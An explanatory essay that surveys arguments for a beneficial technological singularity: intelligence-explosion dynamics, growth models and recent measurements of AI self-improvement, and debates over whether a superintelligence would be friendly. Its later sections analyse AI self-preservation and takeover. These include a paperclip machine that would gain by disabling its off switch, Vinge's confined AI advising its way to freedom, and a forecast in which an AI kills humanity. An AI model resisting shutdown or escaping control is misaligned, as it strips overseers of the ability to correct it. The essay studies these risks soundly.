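# The optimistic case for a technological singularity

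## What is a technological singularity, and what would make one good?

A technological singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change too fast or too strange for people today to foresee. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Some of them expect it to end humanity, while others think that better minds than ours could end poverty and involuntary death and make possible kinds of experience that no human has had.

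The optimists expect such minds to arrive by one of three routes. Engineers might build machines that are smarter than people and benevolent. Humans might raise their own intelligence by changing their genes or their brains. Or humans and machines might merge. Each route needs different things to go right. Writers use the word "singularity" for at least three ideas, which obscures some of these differences.

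### Three ideas under one name

The word "singularity" is older than the theory. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which his friend John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the term, quotes this remark but thinks von Neumann was referring to ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

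AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted later uses of the term "singularity" into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each school, he separated a modest core claim from a much bolder one.

The first school, whose best-known member is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, focuses on accelerating change. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the past few decades are a poor guide to how much will change in the next few. The bold version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when a given invention will arrive. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood quotes Kurzweil's definition of the singularity as a future period in which technical change is so rapid and deep that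 it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expects machines to surpass us, but his definition doesn't require it.

Vinge's school describes the singularity as a horizon beyond which the future would differ in kind from anything we know, because humans would no longer be the cleverest creatures on the planet, as they always have been. In the bold version, that future is wholly unpredictable, since predicting what a superhuman mind will do would require being just as clever. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge compared our grasp of such a future to a flatworm's grasp of opera.

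The third idea is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which minds get better at improving minds. It goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop that needs only better software from loops that also need better chips or more chip production. The bold claim, in Yudkowsky's essay, is that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains.

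The schools' core claims are reasonably compatible, but their bold claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to the year 2099. The forecaster is guessing what superhuman minds will do, which the horizon school says is impossible. He is also assuming that those minds won't change the rate of doubling, which makes no sense if there is an intelligence explosion.

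If the singularity is a horizon beyond which nothing can be predicted, nobody has more reason to expect a good outcome than a bad one. An optimist therefore has to claim that something about the outcome can be predicted, even if the details can't. Wood defends a position of this sort with the example of a nuclear bomb on a random trigger. We can't predict when it will go off, but we can predict that the result will be terrible. The example supports predictions about the size of a change, but it gives less support to predictions that the change will be good, because we know what bombs do and have no experience of superintelligence. To argue that the change will be good, an optimist has to say something about what the new minds will want.

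### Vinge's essay

Most later discussion starts from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper written for a NASA symposium. Vinge defines the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he attributes it to a single cause, the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Without them, he thinks, we would only get a wealth of new technology that society never fully absorbs.

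He expects a break in history based on an analogy. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, through trials in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran them faster still would be to us roughly what we are to other animals, and it could work on making even better minds.

Vinge lists four ways in which such a mind might come about:

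- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Intelligence amplification is any genetic, medical or technical method of raising human intelligence. Vinge used the term mainly for computer networks and human-computer interfaces, and he thought it "a much easier road" than AI. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest problems of development in humans, so building on a working mind should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then making one from nothing. He thought the process had already begun, because a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks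 on any written intelligence test. He wanted to take it further, with chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, software that would let a group think better than its members, and eventually direct connections to the brain.

The gap in this argument is its assumption that engineers must understand minds before they can build one. A few pages earlier, Vinge imagines the decisive breakthrough surprising researchers who believed they were only adjusting some parameters. If a machine mind can emerge that way, amplification loses much of its head start.

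Vinge was also unsure that amplifying human intelligence would be safer, though he had hoped to show that it was. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have made competition feel deadly to humans, and Vinge allowed that a creature without that ancestry might be much kinder. He didn't think controlling the machines would make them safe either. A mind that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would, over years of its own time, come up with helpful advice that would incidentally free it. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would then build a version without them.

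His worst case includes human extinction and, possibly more frightening to him, a world in which minds about as capable as ours survive only as components of larger ones. In his best case, humans become their own successors, those who decline to change are treated kindly, and people can live for as long as they can make the universe last. The successors would be posthumans, beings who descend or develop from humans and whose capacities far exceed the present human maximum.

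He doesn't choose between the best and worst cases or say which is likelier, because the best case starts to trouble him too. A mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up repeating itself like a loop of tape, while one that kept growing would eventually feel little kinship with the person it began as. If minds could exchange thoughts at very high speed, pieces of a self could be copied, merged or resized to suit the task. He writes that this fulfils our happiest dreams from one angle, but looks a lot like the worst case from another.

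Vinge ends by doubting whether a singularity can be judged good or evil, because those ideas assume separate, stable minds with limited communication between them, and the new era may not contain such minds. He still expects some ethics to carry over. One candidate is a rule he recalls from I. J. Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, though Vinge admits that most of his friends don't believe in it.

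Vinge's doubt is serious for people who would merge or expand their minds, but it has much less force for everyone else. Someone who dies in the transition, or who lives on unchanged and in misery, has done badly by ordinary standards. Those standards therefore still apply to much of the question of whether the singularity would be good.

In his 2003 notes to the essay, which a 2013 anthology prints under the title *Technological Singularity*, Vinge contrasts a hard takeoff, in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, with a soft one that takes decades or longer. People could plan and experiment their way through a soft takeoff. A hard one would be more like an avalanche, and he thought the most nightmarish kind would come from an arms race between two states.

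### Replacement, fusion or co-evolution

Vinge grouped possible futures by how a superhuman mind might arise, while the philosopher David Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, groups them by what happens to humans. Pearce's three scenarios lead to the three routes.

In the replacement scenario, software improves itself so quickly that slow-thinking humans cease to matter. Pearce associates this scenario with Good and Yudkowsky's institute, whose researchers think an unfriendly machine is the most likely result. The hopeful version depends on friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay that way as it improves itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treats benevolence as something designers have to build in. Researchers today more often speak of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value.

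In fusion, Kurzweil's scenario, people get brain implants, scientists reverse-engineer the brain by around mid-century, and people eventually move their minds into a medium more durable than biological tissue.

Pearce believes in the co-evolution scenario, in which humans rewrite their own genes and brains with the help of ever better software. As they become smarter, they can devise better tools for the next round. He acknowledges the objection that biology is slow. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in the twentieth century, and that rise may since have stopped in well-nourished Western populations. He replies that AI will speed up the editing.

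His case against the other two scenarios rests on consciousness. He argues that a full superintelligence would have to understand experience as well as mathematics, and that an ordinary digital computer can never be a unified subject of experience. He suggests that the unity of a human mind comes from quantum states in the brain that last less than a millionth of a billionth of a second. He admits that this is a conjecture, and at one point calls his link between physics and experience "little more than philosophical hand-waving". He also acknowledges that most AI researchers reject the premise.

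Even if Pearce is right, and a world of digital machines would contain nobody to enjoy it, that is a strong reason not to want such a world but does not make it unlikely. Pearce notes that Deep Blue and Watson beat the best humans at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without needing conscious minds, and a machine might outdo us at strategy or engineering without being conscious either. He adds that people could switch the machine off at the mains unless it could track and outwit them in real time. How long they could still do that depends on engineering much more than on the theory of consciousness.

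### How much optimism?

We need to define a good singularity before we can say how likely one is. The novelist David Brin, whom Wood quotes, gives a usable description. In Brin's "positive singularity", ordinary people have every chance to share in the advances and improve themselves dramatically, nobody forces them to, and the result does not too badly betray the decent values we hold now. Pearce sets a broader standard, counting an AI as friendly only if it is friendly to every creature that can feel. He points out that a pig on a factory farm might not see a machine that served only human wishes as friendly.

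Optimism about such an outcome can mean believing that it is possible, that it is likely, or that it is worth pursuing despite the danger. A person can hold either of the last two views without the other. Someone who thinks a good outcome is 80% likely may still refuse to go ahead if the other 20% is extinction, and a 20% chance of success may be enough for someone who thinks every alternative looks worse.

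Vinge holds only the weakest view. He describes a good outcome but never calls it probable. He has little reason to ask whether we should pursue the singularity, because he thinks competition will produce it if it is possible, whatever governments decide, and that we can at most influence the starting conditions. In the 2007 talk, he calls the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future, but this ranks it only against other futures that avoid catastrophe. He doesn't say there how probable catastrophe is.

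Kurzweil thinks a good outcome is likely. In his account, people transform themselves, continuing a trend already under way, and thereby escape death. But he described the coming period as neither utopian nor dystopian.

Yudkowsky held the third view fervently in his early writing. In a 1996 announcement of his web pages, he offered an interim meaning of life, which was to get to the singularity "as fast as possible". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works towards it. He hoped this would bring endless growth for every human being, provided that did not go against the ultimate good. He accepted that such growth might be out of reach, because a superintelligence might have no reason to be fond of us. He had once felt sure that a superintelligent being would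 be super-ethical, and that humans would recognise its ethics as kindness and love. By the time he revised the text in 2001, he still thought the first claim was probably true, but he marked the second "unknown".

Pearce is the most confident of the four. Although he calls social prophecy a minefield, he forecasts that enhanced biological minds will live on "gradients" of bliss and can abolish suffering throughout the living world. Brin thinks nobody can prove one path more likely than another, because any model we build now describes a system far simpler than the one to come. This counts against Pearce and Kurzweil, but not against Vinge, and perhaps not against the early Yudkowsky, since a person can think a gamble worth taking without claiming to know the exact odds.

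The full optimistic case, on which the singularity comes soon, turns out well and deserves our effort, needs seven assumptions:

- Growth runs away. Each gain in intelligence makes the next one easy enough that the process does not stall. In his 2003 notes Vinge gave what he considered the best reason for doubt, that engineers might have all the hardware they need and never master the software.
- The new minds are benevolent, and stay so as they change. This applies to enhanced humans as much as to machines.
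- The person survives. Whoever merges with a machine, or grows far beyond their old self, is still there afterwards to benefit.
- The benefits come fast. Superintelligence turns into cures and wealth within a time that matters to people now alive.
- The gains reach nearly everyone, including those who decline to change, and no small elite keeps them.
- The life on offer is worth living, for thousands of years if need be.
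- The risk is acceptable, given what we stand to lose and what would happen if we waited or never tried.

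## Why would intelligence start to run away?

The optimistic case depends on intelligence continuing to grow. The usual reason for expecting this is an argument I. J. Good made in 1965, and most of the debate since then has been about a premise he left out.

### Good's argument and the missing premise

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. If people had designed it, it could therefore design machines better than itself. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

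The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because his premises establish only one round of improvement. An explosion needs many rounds, with gains that don't shrink too quickly from one to the next.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a series of machines, each designed by the one before and more intelligent than its designer by a set margin. The series continues only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this missing premise the proportionality thesis. It doesn't have to hold forever, because if each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations will multiply intelligence a hundredfold, which Chalmers gives as an example of what might count as superintelligence.

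Chalmers sees three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent minds might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and a 2.5% gain in the one after. Even if that series continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21%.

Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. It needs only a skill, such as programming, that can be used to build systems with more of that skill. Other abilities will then grow only to the extent that they correlate with it. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This is a difficulty for optimists, who hope for both.

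In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the problem as one of investment. A mind can invest its thinking in getting more computing power, faster computers or better methods of thought, and the outcome depends on how much extra thinking it gets back. If returns fall steeply, the process stalls, and millions of artificial copies of John von Neumann achieve little more than one. If returns stay roughly level, the economy speeds up gradually as machines take over more of its mental work. If returns are high and come quickly, a single AI could race ahead of everyone else.

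Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. He adds that the people who invented farming, science and computers could never use what they gained to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make such improvements to itself. He admits that the evolutionary comparison is heavily simplified. It also covers intelligence only up to the human level, while the argument for an explosion concerns higher levels.

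### The growth equation

A single equation can describe a fizzle, steady growth or an explosion:

dI/dt = a·I^k

Here I is the level of intelligence, t is time, and dI/dt is the speed at which intelligence grows. The constant a sets the general pace. The exponent k sets how strongly growth depends on intelligence, so doubling I multiplies the speed of growth by 2^k. If every generation takes the same time, Chalmers's proportionality thesis means k = 1.

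Suppose that intelligence starts at 1 and that a is 1 per year.

| Value of k | Time taken by the first three doublings | Intelligence after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 months, 14 months, 20 months | 36 |
| 1 | 8 months each | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks | none: the curve goes to infinity after one year |

When k is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. When k is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve passes every finite value before a fixed date.

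Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a model from the economics of research to explain what could raise or lower k. The model describes growth in the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work the software does with a given amount of computing power. Two things hold back progress: ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. With a fixed number of human researchers, k is always below 1.

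AI research could speed itself up because more efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and that twice the workforce gets 50% more done. If the problems have meanwhile become hard enough to cut everyone's productivity by a quarter, the growth rate still rises, because 1.5 × 0.75 is about 1.13. If they cut productivity by half, the growth rate falls by a quarter and the process fades. Ord points out that this is a model of a growing labour force. Machines could also work on becoming more intelligent, so a real explosion might be faster.

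Adding researchers helps less if they lack the computing power to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If AI researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays the same, they will have to share the chips, and k will fall. Adding chips raises k again. Better AI brings in money to buy chips and data, which improve AI further, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower.

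### How long is a cycle?

The equation assumes that every small gain feeds back at once. In practice, a gain feeds back only after people or AI systems have finished building the next system. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and he shows that it matters more than economists' models suggest.

If k = 2 again but the gains feed back only once a year, intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four years. This growth is extremely fast, but intelligence never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Intelligence can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shrink towards zero quickly.

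The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers themselves. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

Ord doubts that cycles can keep shrinking like this. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks, in seconds. But designing a better way to train the model takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. He expects the fast cycles to run out of improvements soon if the slow ones don't progress.

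He finds it plausible that growth would start out exponential at a human pace, then become faster than exponential as AI takes over the research and cycles get shorter. Once cycles couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and eventually level off. Growth would not become infinite, but most of the optimistic case would still hold, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

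Yudkowsky illustrates how much delay matters with the first artificial self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction took two minutes to double because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. With the same multiplication and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The main obstacle to human intelligence running away by itself is delay. A human generation takes about 25 years, while a new version of software takes months. If, for illustration, each cycle raised intelligence by 30%, humans would get through two cycles in fifty years and become 1.7 times as intelligent. Software with a new version every six months would get through a hundred cycles in that time and improve by a factor of about 2.5 × 10^11.

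Gains of 30% are unlikely to last for a hundred cycles, so the second figure is not a forecast. But the software needs only two cycles, or one year, to match fifty years of human progress. For humans to keep up with it over the full fifty years, each generation would have to be about 500,000 times as intelligent as the one before.

Even if returns on intelligence are high, the human loop has little chance to compound, because it completes only two cycles in fifty years. Genetic methods might raise the gain per generation or shorten the wait between generations, and drugs or implants that work in adults would avoid the wait. Even then, Chalmers expects the slowness of biological tissue, and perhaps the brain's architecture, to set limits. He thinks enhancement that keeps a biological core will be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

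The same problem affects Pearce's hope that humans and their software will improve together. Software has a shorter improvement cycle, so it would tend to outpace the people it was helping. Enhancing people could still be well worthwhile, since one generation of cleverer people might cure diseases or build safer machines even without runaway growth.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to suppose that machines can have general intelligence and might come close to ours. He objects to the idea that their intelligence will then keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond the average human's. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered. Fast growth often stops. In 1960, when the world's population was growing faster than exponentially, one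 famous model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's most convincing objection is to Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, makes the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers.

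So the Turing example can't support the thesis. That leaves the thesis unproven, and to make it improbable Thorstad relies on obstacles to growth.

One obstacle is that good ideas become harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so handing them to machines won't remove it.

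Thorstad is right that research problems get harder, but Ord's model already includes this difficulty and can still produce an explosion. Chips kept improving at a steady rate through an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity because the industry kept adding people and money. Thorstad calls this effort unsustainable, and for human researchers he is probably right. But an AI loop produces more of its own researchers as it goes. Whether it accelerates depends on whether this workforce grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems, which we can't tell from the decline in productivity alone.

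Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. Yudkowsky notes that an intelligent agent, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways around its bottlenecks. That is a reason to expect it to get around some of them, but it would be surprising if it got around them all, since someone still has to build the factories and power stations. An optimist can reply that a loop limited to ten times the human pace would still change the world very quickly, as Ord's example shows. This claim is weaker than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, though the optimist may not lose much by settling for it.

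Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens the chess and Go examples, but not the weather and oil ones. Both games use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially if we measure it by its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

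For the same reason, optimists should be careful about exponential curves. Thorstad challenged them to name a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. One candidate is the time horizon used by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, but Ord warns that an AI's horizon could become infinite without the AI being as intelligent as a human, because an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks in the test.

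The remaining obstacle Thorstad raises is physical limits. They guarantee that growth will stop somewhere, but their existence doesn't establish where, and Chalmers doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

### Is AI research running away yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether k is above 1 today. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training, stopped growing. As of September 2026, they conclude that it probably would not, but that the loop is getting stronger.

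The calculation multiplies three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1:

- **The return on research.** Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues put this at 1.
- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** Nobody has measured this directly.
- **The effect of more efficient software on AI capability.** They put this at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

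The unknown quantity therefore has to be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

A rough estimate of the real figure comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a total gain of about ninefold.

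Even 9% is probably too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and labour is only one input to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. But the calculation averages over more than a year of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point has been rising.

The threshold is uncertain too. The figure for software efficiency comes from a 2024 study, but a 2026 estimate has efficiency improving tenfold a year. Using the newer figure in the same calculation, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But research inputs are also growing faster than they were, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold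 in six months. "Not yet" is a reasonable reading of these numbers, but small changes in them could overturn it.

More direct signs suggest that AI is doing a larger share of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. However, lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and neither figure shows that AI is improving faster as a result.

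Watching the pace of progress may not settle whether intelligence will run away either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles. A laboratory could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, or make rapid progress while still below 1, for instance by buying more chips. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can never prove or rule out an explosion, because k may change later. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

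A loop could also run away in some skills but not others. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely outcome in the near term, with the fastest progress in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. As in Chalmers's point about related abilities, an AI that became vastly better at improving its own code would not automatically become better at medicine, and the optimistic case requires improvement in both.

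The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) is more sceptical in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, which he wrote in October, just after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI. He accepts that many of AI's claimed results are correct, but he denies that they show a system able to sustain its own improvement. AlphaZero, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve each improve only part of the machinery. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go within a framework that humans had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve improves algorithms that engineers use to train the model it runs on.

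Klainerman compares them to attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the components, but they can't get them to keep one another going. He also argues that a machine can only optimize towards a target someone has given it, and he asks what target could have led to calculus or quantum mechanics.

His distinction between improving the parts and closing the loop is a good one, and it fits the estimate that the loop does not yet sustain itself. He also predicts that humans will supply the major new ideas in AI for the foreseeable future, but this rests more on his view of creativity than on any measurement. Progress can also speed up while humans remain part of the research process, as it can in Cunningham and colleagues' model. But if AI needs new concepts that only people can supply, those concepts will be the tenth of the process that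 can't go faster, and growth will slow once the machines have used up the easier improvements.

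## Why would a superintelligence be friendly?

Runaway growth in intelligence would be good for us only if the minds it produced treated us well. Some optimists think this would happen by itself, because a mind that understood enough would also be kind. Others think engineers will have to build the kindness in, which requires the engineers to decide what to build.

### Does kindness come with intelligence?

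When he was young, Yudkowsky was confident that a superintelligence would be kind, but he later lost that confidence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) attributes his early view to a blunder about how morality works that he made at sixteen. He did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

Pearce still holds a version of the hope because he thinks a full superintelligence would understand other minds from the inside. He argues that to know what agony is, you have to feel something with the quality of agony, and that nobody can do that and stay indifferent. He compares this to mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. A person who felt every pain in the room that way would have as much reason to relieve a stranger's pain as her own. On this view, selfishness is a kind of ignorance that more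 intelligence should remove.

Con artists and torturers seem to be counterexamples, since they understand their victims rather well. Pearce can fairly reply that they only understand what their victims will do, and that a torturer who really felt what he was inflicting would stop. But then his argument doesn't support the conclusion that optimists about machines want, because a machine could outwit us without sharing our feelings, and Pearce himself doesn't think a digital computer could share them. His argument gives some reason to expect kindness from enhanced humans whose brains let them share each other's experience, but no reason to expect it from software. Even a mind that felt all our pain might conclude that the surest way to end it was to kill us painlessly.

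Moral realists have a different argument. If moral truths exist whatever anyone thinks of them, as mathematical truths seem to, a superintelligence should be better than we are at discovering both. For this to help us, the moral truths would have to favour our survival, and a mind that knew what was right would have to act on it, which many humans fail to do.

Followers of Kant think that reason itself closes this second gap. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, agrees, citing Kant's rule that you should act only on principles you could will everyone to follow. But a machine that works out which action will produce the most paperclips can ignore this rule without making any mistake in its calculations. A Kantian can say that such a machine isn't fully rational, but it could still be extremely good at achieving its goal, which is the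 sense of "intelligent" that matters for our safety. Philosophers haven't settled whether moral realism is true, and anyone who relied on it instead of designing for safety would find out whether it was true too late to act on the answer.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel draws on evolution to suggest that moderate compassion is an "attractor", a pattern into which many different complex systems tend to settle. In a small tribe, each member survives better if the others are alive and healthy, so kindness is an advantage even between people who aren't related. He admits he finds it harder to see how compassion would evolve in a society as large as modern America. The bigger difficulty is that tribal kindness develops among creatures who need one another, and a superintelligence might need us only for a while, to run the power stations and make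 the chips.

### What intelligence leaves open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The usual argument is that intelligence, in the sense relevant here, is skill at finding actions that lead to a goal. A machine that can work out which drug would cure the most people can use the same knowledge to work out which would kill the most. Exceptions include a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal and one whose overriding goal is to be unintelligent.

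If the orthogonality thesis is true, no level of intelligence guarantees kindness. But the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely they are, and engineers don't choose minds at random. An optimist can accept it and still expect a machine trained on human writing to pick up mostly human goals, so critics who treat the thesis as evidence of doom are inferring more than it supports.

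An optimist might also hope that AI models become kinder as they become more capable. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger and psychiatrist Alexander points out that the models best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasting, and he cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. But these results measure ability, and friendliness depends on what a model would choose to do. A model could write better essays on ethics without being any more inclined to act on them.

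Alexander's opponent, the psychologist Steven Pinker, finds it reassuring that intelligence and goals are separate. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that the desire to dominate comes from natural selection, which made humans compete but did not shape machines. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, still calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including the one in which a machine consumes our bodies to make paperclips. He thinks they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Commenters under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quote him mocking the idea of a tool that develops an "alpha-male lust for domination".

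Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to rule. By the same reasoning, it doesn't bring kindness, so his argument counts against Pearce as well as the pessimists. But the commenters reasonably reply that a machine could take over without any such desire. Clark describes the argument, known as instrumental convergence: almost any capable system with a goal will find it useful to stay switched on, protect its goal from alteration, acquire resources and improve its own abilities.

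Suppose, for example, that a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it estimates that it will make a million if it keeps running but ten thousand if someone switches it off today. A 5% chance of being switched off lowers its expected output by 49,500 paperclips. The machine therefore has a reason to disable the switch if doing so would reduce its output by less than that. It would have this reason even if it felt no fear and didn't enjoy winning.

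*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens by quoting the grim ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, then kills the remaining humans because they have become "too much of an impediment". There are many reasons to find this story far-fetched, but Pinker's objection that machines lack a drive to dominate isn't one of them, because the AI in the story gets no pleasure from ruling anybody.

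Whether a machine gains by disabling its off switch depends on its goal. A machine whose goal is to translate one page in the next minute gains very little. If it also gives great weight to staying within its permissions, it would lose more than it gained. Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the whole idea is too murky to have predicted much, and that even on its best reading it is a poor model of how AI behaves. This is a reasonable complaint about the phrase "almost any goal", but a machine with a vast, open-ended goal and no other values still has reason to take what it can and to resist correction.

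A superintelligence that wanted power would also not necessarily be able to get it. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* points out that physicists don't run the world, and that presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority. This makes it less plausible that a lone machine could gain power by outwitting everyone. But the paper also predicts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and the goals of those firms would still matter to the people living among them.

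### Designing goals that can be corrected

If intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goal, designers have to supply one, and they will probably get it wrong at first. Yudkowsky started from this problem in *Creating Friendly AI*. He defined friendliness by behaviour and summarised it for human readers as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He didn't think a programmer could simply type this in. He also thought designers couldn't rely on the machine staying unintelligent or believing falsehoods, because such safeguards would fail as it got smarter.

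Yudkowsky considered the sceptic's story of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it. The story shocks people because they know at once that a friendly machine wouldn't do this. Yudkowsky inferred that the standard of friendliness already exists in human heads, in more detail than anyone could write down. A machine that fully understood it might not have to trade safety against usefulness.

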